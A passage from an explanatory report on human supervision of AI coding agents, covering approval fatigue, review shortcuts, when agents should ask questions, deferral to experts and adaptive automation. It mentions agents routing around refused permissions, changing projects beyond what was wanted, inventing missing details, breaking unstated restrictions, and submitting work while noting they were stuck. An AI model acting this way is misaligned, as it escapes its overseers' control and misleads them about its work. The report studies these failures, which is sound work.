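Anthropic also ran a test that avoids this problem. It hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

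Approval fatigue would produce a decline like this. Another possible cause is that careless testers received more of the late commands, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. But even if developers were three times as careful with their own projects, they would miss more than half of such commands. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to stop asking for approval by default. Willison (2026), an independent software developer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, still accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe.

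People did much better in an experiment where the requests were fewer and clearer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of these seven and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required.

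Some of the unrequested actions were arguably welcome. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and they blocked about two-thirds of the other unrequested actions. They had several advantages over the coding testers. Each prompt described the action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them should have been refused. A coding agent's supervisor may see fifty harmless commands before a dangerous one. That task is closer to watching Mackworth's pointer for a rare double jump.

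Yan's experiment also shows that a supervisor's sense of being in control is poor evidence that the supervision works. Another 35 people first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for four rules in five. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall they blocked only about 40%, yet they felt about as much in control as the people who had blocked 60%. The difference in blocking is less certain than it looks, because Yan assigned some of the rule-writers to their group without randomising.

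### What developers say they check

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse.

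However, about 77% of them check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Someone who approves 190 requests to read files with little scrutiny and studies the 10 that would change the database is using limited attention well, and might still approve 97% of all 200. This approach fails when a dangerous request looks harmless, as the setup script does.

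Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for lax approval, because a command that deletes records or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

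Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who weren't). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Approving a familiar command without studying it can be reasonable, though, and the researchers didn't ask whether these approvals had done any harm.

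Refusing or granting permission can give a person less control than it appears to. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had permission for all of these changes, but it made more than the person wanted.

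Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals. If the engineer was tired and clicked "allow" forty times because a release was due, the software would treat those approvals as the engineer's preferences.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of what happens when people stop approving each action. The study analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. It measured how often people used full automatic approval, in which the agent never asks for permission, and how often they interrupted a turn, the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. On the API, it looked at tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command.

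| Measure | Newer users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing how they supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The rival interpretation is that experienced users simply check less.

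The rise in interruptions is evidence for the first view, since someone who never looks at the agent has little reason to stop it. But 9% of turns is still a small share, and the data don't show whether users were watching and satisfied during the other 91% or not watching at all. The study also gives other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users approve each action partly because that is the default setting.

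The two groups may also differ in other ways. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. These people may have been unusually confident or skilled from the start, so the change from 20% to 40% doesn't necessarily mean that individuals became more trusting.

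The two trends alone don't show whether experienced users step in more or less often, because that depends on how many permission requests each turn brings. For a rough calculation, suppose each turn brings three requests and people refuse 7% of them. Automatically approving 20 more turns in every hundred removes 60 requests, and with them about four refusals. Experienced users also interrupt about four more times per hundred turns, so the total stays about the same. If each turn brings ten requests, however, they make 14 fewer refusals and still only about four more interruptions.

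The reasons people interrupt an agent matter more than the number of interruptions. In 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help. Stopping a dangerous command was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that. Developers in Wu and colleagues' study gave similar answers. About 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

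Interrupting an agent works well for correcting its direction, because a wrong approach takes a while to do damage, but it is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls on the API appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls in a day would make four such calls.

Other studies give the monitoring interpretation mixed support. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. Salerno and colleagues found that 69% of their respondents interrupt, redirect or stop agents, while 40% let them run with little active monitoring. These shares total more than 100%, so some people must do both, depending on the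 task.

The fall in human involvement from 87% to 67% is easier to explain, because a one-line edit may need only one approval, while an agent writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) takes far too many steps for anyone to approve each one. Both figures are upper limits because Claude did the classifying and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, since a prompt from a customer's automated system can look like a person's instruction.

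Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Supervising complex work therefore depends partly on the agent recognising that it needs help. The study can't show whether Claude Code asks at the right moments.

Both interpretations are probably partly right, but about different kinds of error. Experienced users probably notice when an agent has misunderstood them but look less closely at individual commands. That is a reasonable tradeoff for most tasks, but not for the database unless the company has a backup.

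### Shortcuts in reviewing agents' work

Some people who stop approving each action don't watch the agent either. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. The developers instead set limits in advance, agreed on a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was often little to watch.

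Reviewing the result was hard because there was so much code and the developers hadn't written it. Each time the agent fixed one problem, they also had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. They coped by using four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes for anything odd.
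- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone can read, and the estimates of reading time at Anthropic support that. But some shortcuts are riskier than others. Tests are a strong check if the engineer wrote or at least studied them, but a weak one if the agent wrote both the tests and the code from the same mistaken idea about the customer records. Reading the agent's summary mainly checks whether its account is consistent. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area is the most worrying shortcut, because it removes the check where the person is least able to notice an error. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked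 legit".

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed how such reviews fail. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they missed defects that produced no visible error, because they never ran the one check that would have exposed them. Some also misread the evidence they gathered. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. Counting the tests they ran or the files they opened would have made their reviews look thorough.

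### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

A lasting loss of ability would be a much bigger problem than fatigue over an afternoon. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents cause both, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents that ask for permission.

One argument is that approving each action can weaken the person's control. Reviewing an action properly means keeping track of the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, but a long run of routine requests encourages quick, automatic answers. The agent also does the work that would have kept the reviewer's knowledge fresh, so over time the reviewer becomes less able to recognise errors and less inclined to look for them. Developers may also use the approvals to train or evaluate the next agent. If tired reviewers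 approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who accept a machine's wrong suggestions, studies that link sustained AI use with weaker critical thinking and vigilance, developers' own accounts of tedious supervision, and the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe (Passi is an author of both papers). They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. But writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity during an easier task does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to test the same supervisors without AI before and after months of work with agents. Mitchell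 and colleagues raise the training loop as a possibility, but nobody has measured it yet.

One proposed remedy is to add friction that makes people think before they approve. The engineer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Another remedy is to limit exposure through breaks, shifts, and rotation between supervised and unassisted work. Regular practice without AI would preserve the skills that a reviewer needs. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and dropping output targets that reward fast approval.

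Friction adds to the workload, so it has to be rare. A two-minute question before each of the four irreversible actions in the earlier example would take eight minutes a day. The same question before all 200 commands in the database move would take nearly seven hours, and people would soon type anything to get past it. Rotation also takes time, because a fresh reviewer is alert but, like Bainbridge's plant operators before a shift, has to find out what has been happening. Planted errors would let a company measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which it can't learn from an approval rate. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge individuals. They base the remedies on earlier research and have not tested them as a set on people who supervise agents.

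Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that the effects will be modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The distinction between the tasks is a good one, but the claim about speed is harder to assess, since people may already be adapting when they save their attention for deletions.

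Others think that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that a persuasive one can increase misplaced trust. A survey by Salerno and colleagues supports them. In it, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short an agent's reasoning because of fatigue, lack of time or too much information, though 58% wanted lasting records of what agents do. Some products now let a model screen actions in the person's place, but it allows some harmful actions and blocks some harmless ones.

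Mitchell and colleagues dispute the remaining objection, that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody needs to supervise them. They reply that no one has demonstrated such alignment, that laws and safety policies require human oversight now, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if those preferences come from inattentive reviewers.

Their reply doesn't fully answer a more modest version of this objection. Suppose an agent proposes 20 harmful actions in every thousand and an alert engineer catches half of them, so 10 get through. A better agent proposes only 2, and a bored engineer catches 14% of those, so fewer than 2 get through. The engineer has become a much worse supervisor, but if the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones, the company suffers less harm and the decline in oversight may be acceptable. The company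 would still be wrong to keep treating the engineer's approval as its main protection.

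## When should an agent stop and ask?

An engineer who can't usefully review 200 commands might still review the 10 that matter, if the agent can pick them out. Each time the agent is unsure, it has to decide whether a question is worth the engineer's attention. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* worked out how software could make this choice. "Mixed-initiative" means either the person or the software can take the next step.

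### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability, *p*, that the user wanted to schedule something. It could fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if the user doesn't. Horvitz puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures here are invented:

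| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Weighting the two columns by *p* and 1 − *p* gives the expected value of each option:

- act: *p*
- ask: 0.9*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.2*p*
- do nothing: 0.3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.7*p*

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 0.7 + 0.2*p* = 1 − 0.7*p*, which makes *p* one third. Acting and asking are equally good when *p* = 0.7 + 0.2*p*, which makes *p* 0.875. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and about 88%, and act when it is higher.

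These thresholds change with the user's attention. If the user is concentrating on something else, a question might be worth 0.2 less in both columns. Asking is then the best option only between 56% and 63%. If a question is worth 0.3 less, asking is never the best option. In some cases where the software would have asked, it now does nothing, but in others it acts without anyone checking. Horvitz adds that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is busy, so the software needs a higher probability before it acts.

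The software can also choose when to interrupt. Horvitz found that people took longer to turn to their calendars after opening a long message than a short one, so LookOut waited longer to offer help after a long one. If the user didn't reply to a question, it withdrew. When it couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A coding agent can similarly finish the part it is sure of and leave the rest to the user.

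### What a question is worth

A coding agent already has a task, so doing nothing mostly delays the work, and the choice is usually between going ahead and asking. The following rule for that choice is a simplification with invented figures, not a finding from any study. If the agent's next step is wrong with probability *e*, a mistake costs *L*, the person catches it with probability *q*, and asking costs *c*, the agent should ask when:

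*e* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the database agent's next step has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would take 500 minutes to repair. The engineer needs 3 minutes to consider a request and would catch 80% of such mistakes. Asking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes of repair, more than the 3 minutes it takes, so the agent should ask. If frequent requests have made the engineer so inattentive that they catch only 20% of mistakes, asking saves only 2 minutes of repair and is no longer worthwhile. The engineer has to catch at least 30% of mistakes for the time saved to match the time spent. If a backup cut the repair to 100 minutes, asking would take more time than it saved, even if the engineer still caught 80% of mistakes.

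When deciding whether an agent should ask, count both the time the engineer spends on the request and its effect on how carefully they read the others. A tired engineer might approve a request in 15 seconds, so on time alone it can seem worthwhile even if it saves only 2 minutes. Suppose an agent sends ten requests, each about a step with an expected loss of 10 minutes, and the engineer catches 80% of the mistakes. The requests save 80 minutes. If the agent then adds 40 trivial requests with an expected loss of half a minute each, and the engineer's catch rate falls to 20%, the 50 requests together save only 24 minutes.

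The rule also doesn't account for correct steps that the person blocks by mistake. People in Yan's experiment blocked about 6% of the actions their task required. If each mistaken block takes 10 minutes of the engineer's time, the time saved in the first example falls from 8 minutes to about 7.4.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule that covers requests for missing facts as well as approvals. The agent compares the best it can do now with the best it could do after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. It asks when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Suppose two tables conflict, the agent gives the first a 70% chance of being right, and a wrong choice wastes 100 minutes. Picking the first table would lose 30 minutes on average, so a reliable answer is worth up to 30 minutes. A question has no value if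 the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, even if it is very unsure.

Dong and colleagues had language models make these estimates in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The best setting for each varied with the task and the penalty for asking a question.

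However, the method did badly when the penalty for asking was high, which is the case that matters most for an overloaded supervisor. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat every alternative at the three lowest penalties per question but not at the two highest. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0, so the penalties outweighed the benefit of the answers. The test also deducted the same amount for the tenth question as for the first, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is a simple model of human effort.

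### The price of attention

A question can pay for itself and still not deserve the engineer's time, because another agent has a better one. If the engineer has a fixed number of minutes, a sensible approach is to rank all requests by the expected loss they avert per minute of attention, and work down the list until the minutes run out. Here are five invented requests:

| Request | Loss averted (minutes) | Engineer's time (minutes) | Averted per minute |
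|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent: which of two addresses to keep | 12 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Database agent: delete duplicate records | 24 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Login agent: apply a repair | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Test agent: accept new tests | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Renaming agent: change a setting | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last request isn't worth sending even to an idle engineer, because it takes more time than it saves. An engineer with 15 minutes can deal with the other four. With 11 minutes, only the first three fit, and any extra time would go to the new tests, where each minute averts 1.5 minutes of loss. The value of an engineer's minute is the loss it would avert in its best remaining use, which here is 1.5 minutes. With 8 minutes, only the first two requests fit, and that value rises to 2 minutes.

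Each agent can then apply the earlier rule after multiplying the attention a request takes by the price. The request that saved 8 minutes and took 3 minutes of attention saves about 2.7 minutes per minute of attention, so the agent should send it when the price is 2 but not when it is 4.

Ranking works less well when a few requests are long. If the engineer has 7 minutes and starts with the address question, too little time is left for the duplicates question. Answering that one would have averted more than answering all the other requests that fit into 7 minutes combined.

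The agents need a common ranking because they share one engineer. If each agent kept its own list and the engineer took the first request from each, the engineer would spend 10 minutes and avert about 25 minutes of loss. The common ranking averts 42 minutes of loss in 11 minutes, because the database agent's second request is worth more than the other three agents' requests combined. No agent can work this out from its own task, so a shared program has to collect the requests and tell every agent the current threshold for asking.

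Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate the marginal cost of deferral for a language model that can pass questions to human experts. This is a form of "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to hand to a person. The marginal cost is the cost of the expert's review plus the extra waiting that one more question is expected to cause. The system should hand over a question when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds this marginal cost. As the backlog grows, the marginal cost rises and the system hands over only the least reliable answers.

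In the main test by Saketos and colleagues, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. A new question arrived every round, and the experts could finish one in about 35% of rounds. If waiting carried no penalty, the system should hand over any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. Under their formula, the waiting penalty lowers this cut-off to at most 69%, even with an empty queue. Their model assumes that experts are always right, so a backlog delays reviews but never makes them less accurate. With real reviewers, the penalty for handing over another question should probably rise faster as the queue grows.

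Other researchers limit the experts' workload directly. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases for each expert in each batch, such as a day's work. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) uses long-run limits, and its method learns who is good at which tasks while assigning them. A long-run limit can still allow overloaded days, so a daily or even hourly limit protects a supervisor better.

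### When the estimates are wrong

All of these rules depend on the agent's estimate of its own errors, so the agent is least likely to ask about a mistake when it is most confident that it is right. If the database agent puts its chance of a mistake at 0.2% when it is really 20%, it will value a question at 0.8 minutes instead of 80 and go ahead without asking.

Saketos and colleagues measured a model's confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. Agreement predicted accuracy fairly well in mathematics but hardly at all on medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two small models in the main test were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A system that treated agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best system that learned from the experts' answers.

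A system that learns from experience when to ask can check whether the model was right only by asking. If a few lucky answers make the model look reliable, the system stops asking and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, so the system asks more at first and less as reviews accumulate. An engineer could get some of the same protection by occasionally checking steps where the agent's confidence was high.

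Very large losses cause a different problem. Suppose a step might expose every customer's records, which the company counts as a loss of a million minutes. If the chance is one in ten thousand, asking averts an expected loss of 80 minutes, but if it is one in a million, asking averts less than one. A year of ordinary work isn't enough to tell these two probabilities apart, so the rule's result depends on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, cite a 2025 proof by Plaut, Zhu and Russell that agents must keep asking for help at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. For steps like this, a fixed rule that the agent must always ask, or may never take the step, is safer than a calculation.

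A common ranking also depends on agents reporting their losses accurately. If the test agent estimates the loss from bad tests at 600 minutes instead of 60, its request moves from fourth to first. Anthropic's staff described this problem when they complained that every request sounded equally alarming. A company can reduce the problem by setting the losses itself for each type of action, such as deleting records or spending money, and by comparing each agent's predicted errors with its actual ones.

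### When nobody answers

The asking rule depends on somebody replying. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe couldn't rely on that in their own research group at the University of Southern California, as they describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each member had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Friday learned from the user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask.

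At first, an assistant that had asked a question waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had it decide alone after five minutes without a reply, which led to new failures:

- An assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from past examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
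- One meeting moved almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- An assistant volunteered its user for a presentation that the user did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed wait with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handing over a decision, taking it back and gaining time. They write the fixed wait as H(5)A, which means the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. A longer strategy, eDeA, gives the decision to a person, changes the arrangements to gain time (for instance by delaying the meeting), leaves the decision with the person a little longer, and then lets the agent decide.

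To compare strategies, the agent considers when a reply might come, how good the decision would be, and what the wait would cost by then. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers' model gave these values:

| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide alone | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 |
| Ask, then decide alone | 41.9 |
| Ask, delay the meeting, then decide alone | 42.1 |

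When the user was away from the department and the meeting was large, the agent did no better by asking first than by deciding alone. The best strategy therefore depended on where the user was, which a fixed five-minute wait didn't account for.

An agent waiting for a person's decision should decide for itself when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the person decide. Having already waited a long time isn't in itself a reason to stop. Suppose an engineer's answer would save 30 minutes compared with the agent's guess, and waiting does no harm beyond the lost time. If a reply always takes another 10 minutes on average, however long the agent has waited, the agent should keep waiting. If customers are now locked out and each minute of waiting does as much harm as five minutes of lost time, the remaining wait is equivalent to losing 50 minutes and the agent should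 decide. In practice, a long silence often means that the engineer is away and the reply will probably take longer, which is a good reason to stop waiting.

Buying time is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes. In the researchers' example, it helped most when a reply was neither very likely nor very unlikely. A coding agent can often buy time with little loss by working on a copy of the database or moving on to another part of the task.

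The new assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings between June and December 2000 and never repeated the serious mistakes. However, the researchers were judging their own system and had no comparison group. They had also barred the assistants from delaying any meeting a fourth time, so the 50 delays could not have happened again. Users could add their own prohibitions, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime. The assistants did create a small burden, because some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant treated them as late and delayed the meeting.

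Scerri and colleagues also found that agents ask most when the stakes are intermediate. When rescheduling a meeting did little harm, the agent could safely decide alone. When rescheduling did a lot of harm, the agent could safely leave the meeting time unchanged. The agent also asked less when keeping colleagues waiting became very harmful. It could not risk an unanswered question, so it decided alone even though its decision was likely to be poor. A supervisor may therefore get the fewest questions in an emergency, unless the agent has a safe way to pause.

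### Do language models ask at the right moments?

Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, but tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often notice that something is unclear or missing and continue without asking. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it, but rarely requested clarification when they had to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less often, whether or not the question was ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which ten models asked too rarely, especially late in a conversation, and agents invented missing details instead of asking for them.

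Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or confused three to five pieces of information in each, in ways that an agent would mostly discover only as it worked. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about those gaps. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. On the database tasks, the results were:

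| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9% when it had to ask, and none asked about more than 36% of the gaps.

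The fall in tasks solved overstates how poor the models' judgement was, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass a task. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each gap would ask about all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. The last two columns are more useful to a supervisor. Claude asked about most of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. On the programming tasks, about three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant. Some of these may have been reasonable questions about something other than the planted gaps.

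The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, Claude stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Better uncertainty estimates would help with the first problem but not the second.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks in which the goal, context or restrictions were unclear or missing. Across 20,160 runs, how often agents asked questions varied more with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and context, than with the model. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in 27% of runs with one harness and in 9% to 11% with each of the other three. That one harness accounts for most of the variation, but an engineer whose agent asks too little should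 still try changing the harness before paying for a different model.

Agents in these runs rarely asked about unclear restrictions. When nobody had stated the restrictions, agents finished 78% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke a restriction in every task they finished. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the test, but Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised success from 0% to only 3%. When the goals were missing instead, they estimate that answers would have raised it from 12.5% to 37%. An agent can't be expected to guess every unstated rule, so before it starts, the engineer should tell it what it may not touch.

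Timing matters as well. Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points in a run, whether or not the agent asked. This table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts:

| When the information arrived | Missing goal, short tool-use tasks | Missing input, short tool-use tasks | Missing goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
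| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the short tasks, learning the goal late was no better than never learning it, because the agent had already built the wrong thing. Information about inputs, such as which data to use, lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but in their own results for code repair, even very late answers helped. The groups were small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each. Even so, asking about the goal at the start also makes sense because the engineer has just written the request and is still thinking about it.

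In 300 sessions of simulated company work, the models could choose whether and when to ask questions, and those that asked did so too late for questions about goals to be useful. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3% of its sessions compared with 11%, although the models differ in other ways too.

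A test that rewards only asking would favour an agent that asks about everything, so *Ambig-DS* (2026) also counts questions about fully specified tasks. Trinh and colleagues used the same balance to train a smaller model, giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a reward for the share of gaps it found. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database work also improved its questions on programming work, and vice versa.

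Counting only the per-question points, an agent gains on average by asking any question with more than a one in four chance of being relevant. That may suit an engineer supervising one agent, but an engineer supervising twenty would have to read up to three irrelevant questions for every relevant one from each agent. An agent trained this way therefore still needs information about how much attention its supervisor can currently spare.

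## Should the division of work change as the person gets busier?

A system that tracks how much attention its supervisor can spare could ask fewer questions in busy periods, and could also take over some of the supervisor's work until things are quieter. For example, the engineer might approve every repair to the login system on an ordinary morning, but the agent might apply small repairs alone in the hour before a release.

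Researchers call a changing division of work adaptive automation when the system makes the changes, and adaptable automation when the person does. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, describes the goal as more automation when workload is high and less when it is low.

### Sensing, shifting and shifting back

An adaptive system has to sense the person's workload or some event, decide whether to act, shift tasks to the machine, and later shift them back. Shifting them back matters because too little work can also be a problem. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* therefore describes the aim as keeping a person's workload within a range, with the automation doing less when things become quiet.

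The loop can become unstable because taking over work changes the workload that the system is measuring. Suppose an agent takes over routine approvals when the engineer's utilisation reaches 80%, which frees 20% of the engineer's time. Utilisation drops to 60%. If the system returns the approvals whenever utilisation is below 65%, it returns them at once, utilisation goes back to 80%, and the agent takes them over again. To avoid this, the thresholds must satisfy:

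return threshold < takeover threshold − relief

In this example, the return threshold must be below 60%. If it is 50%, the agent keeps the approvals until the engineer would be busy only 70% of the time without its help.

Workload also fluctuates by chance, so O'Hara and Higgins repeat the advice to wait briefly before switching, in case a peak is about to end. They found no research showing how long each arrangement should last. A long delay prevents needless changes, but help may then arrive after a ten-minute rush is over.

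### What should trigger the change?

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, distinguish four kinds of trigger, plus combinations of them. Each has its own typical errors:

| Trigger | Example for the engineer | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A release is an hour away | It misses overload that nobody foresaw, and helps people who are coping well. |
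| Performance | The engineer has missed a planted error | It usually reacts after the work has got worse, and measuring performance can take many minutes. |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate and brain activity have changed | It can mistake emotion, speech or movement for workload. |
| Model of the operator | People are predicted to become careless after 50 requests | It treats everyone as the average person. |

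Combining triggers can reduce these errors. O'Hara and Higgins found some support for combinations, but too little to recommend a particular one. A system can also act only on clear readings. Afergan's (2014) drone simulator adapted only when its estimate of the operator's state was highly certain. It also changed only parts of the display that the operator had no reason to monitor, so a false reading did little harm. But a system this cautious will miss some people who need help.

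In an office, the calendar and the log of waiting requests are the easiest triggers to use because they need no sensors. They still require some interpretation, since ten unanswered requests may mean that the engineer is overwhelmed or at lunch.

### Does the timing of help matter?

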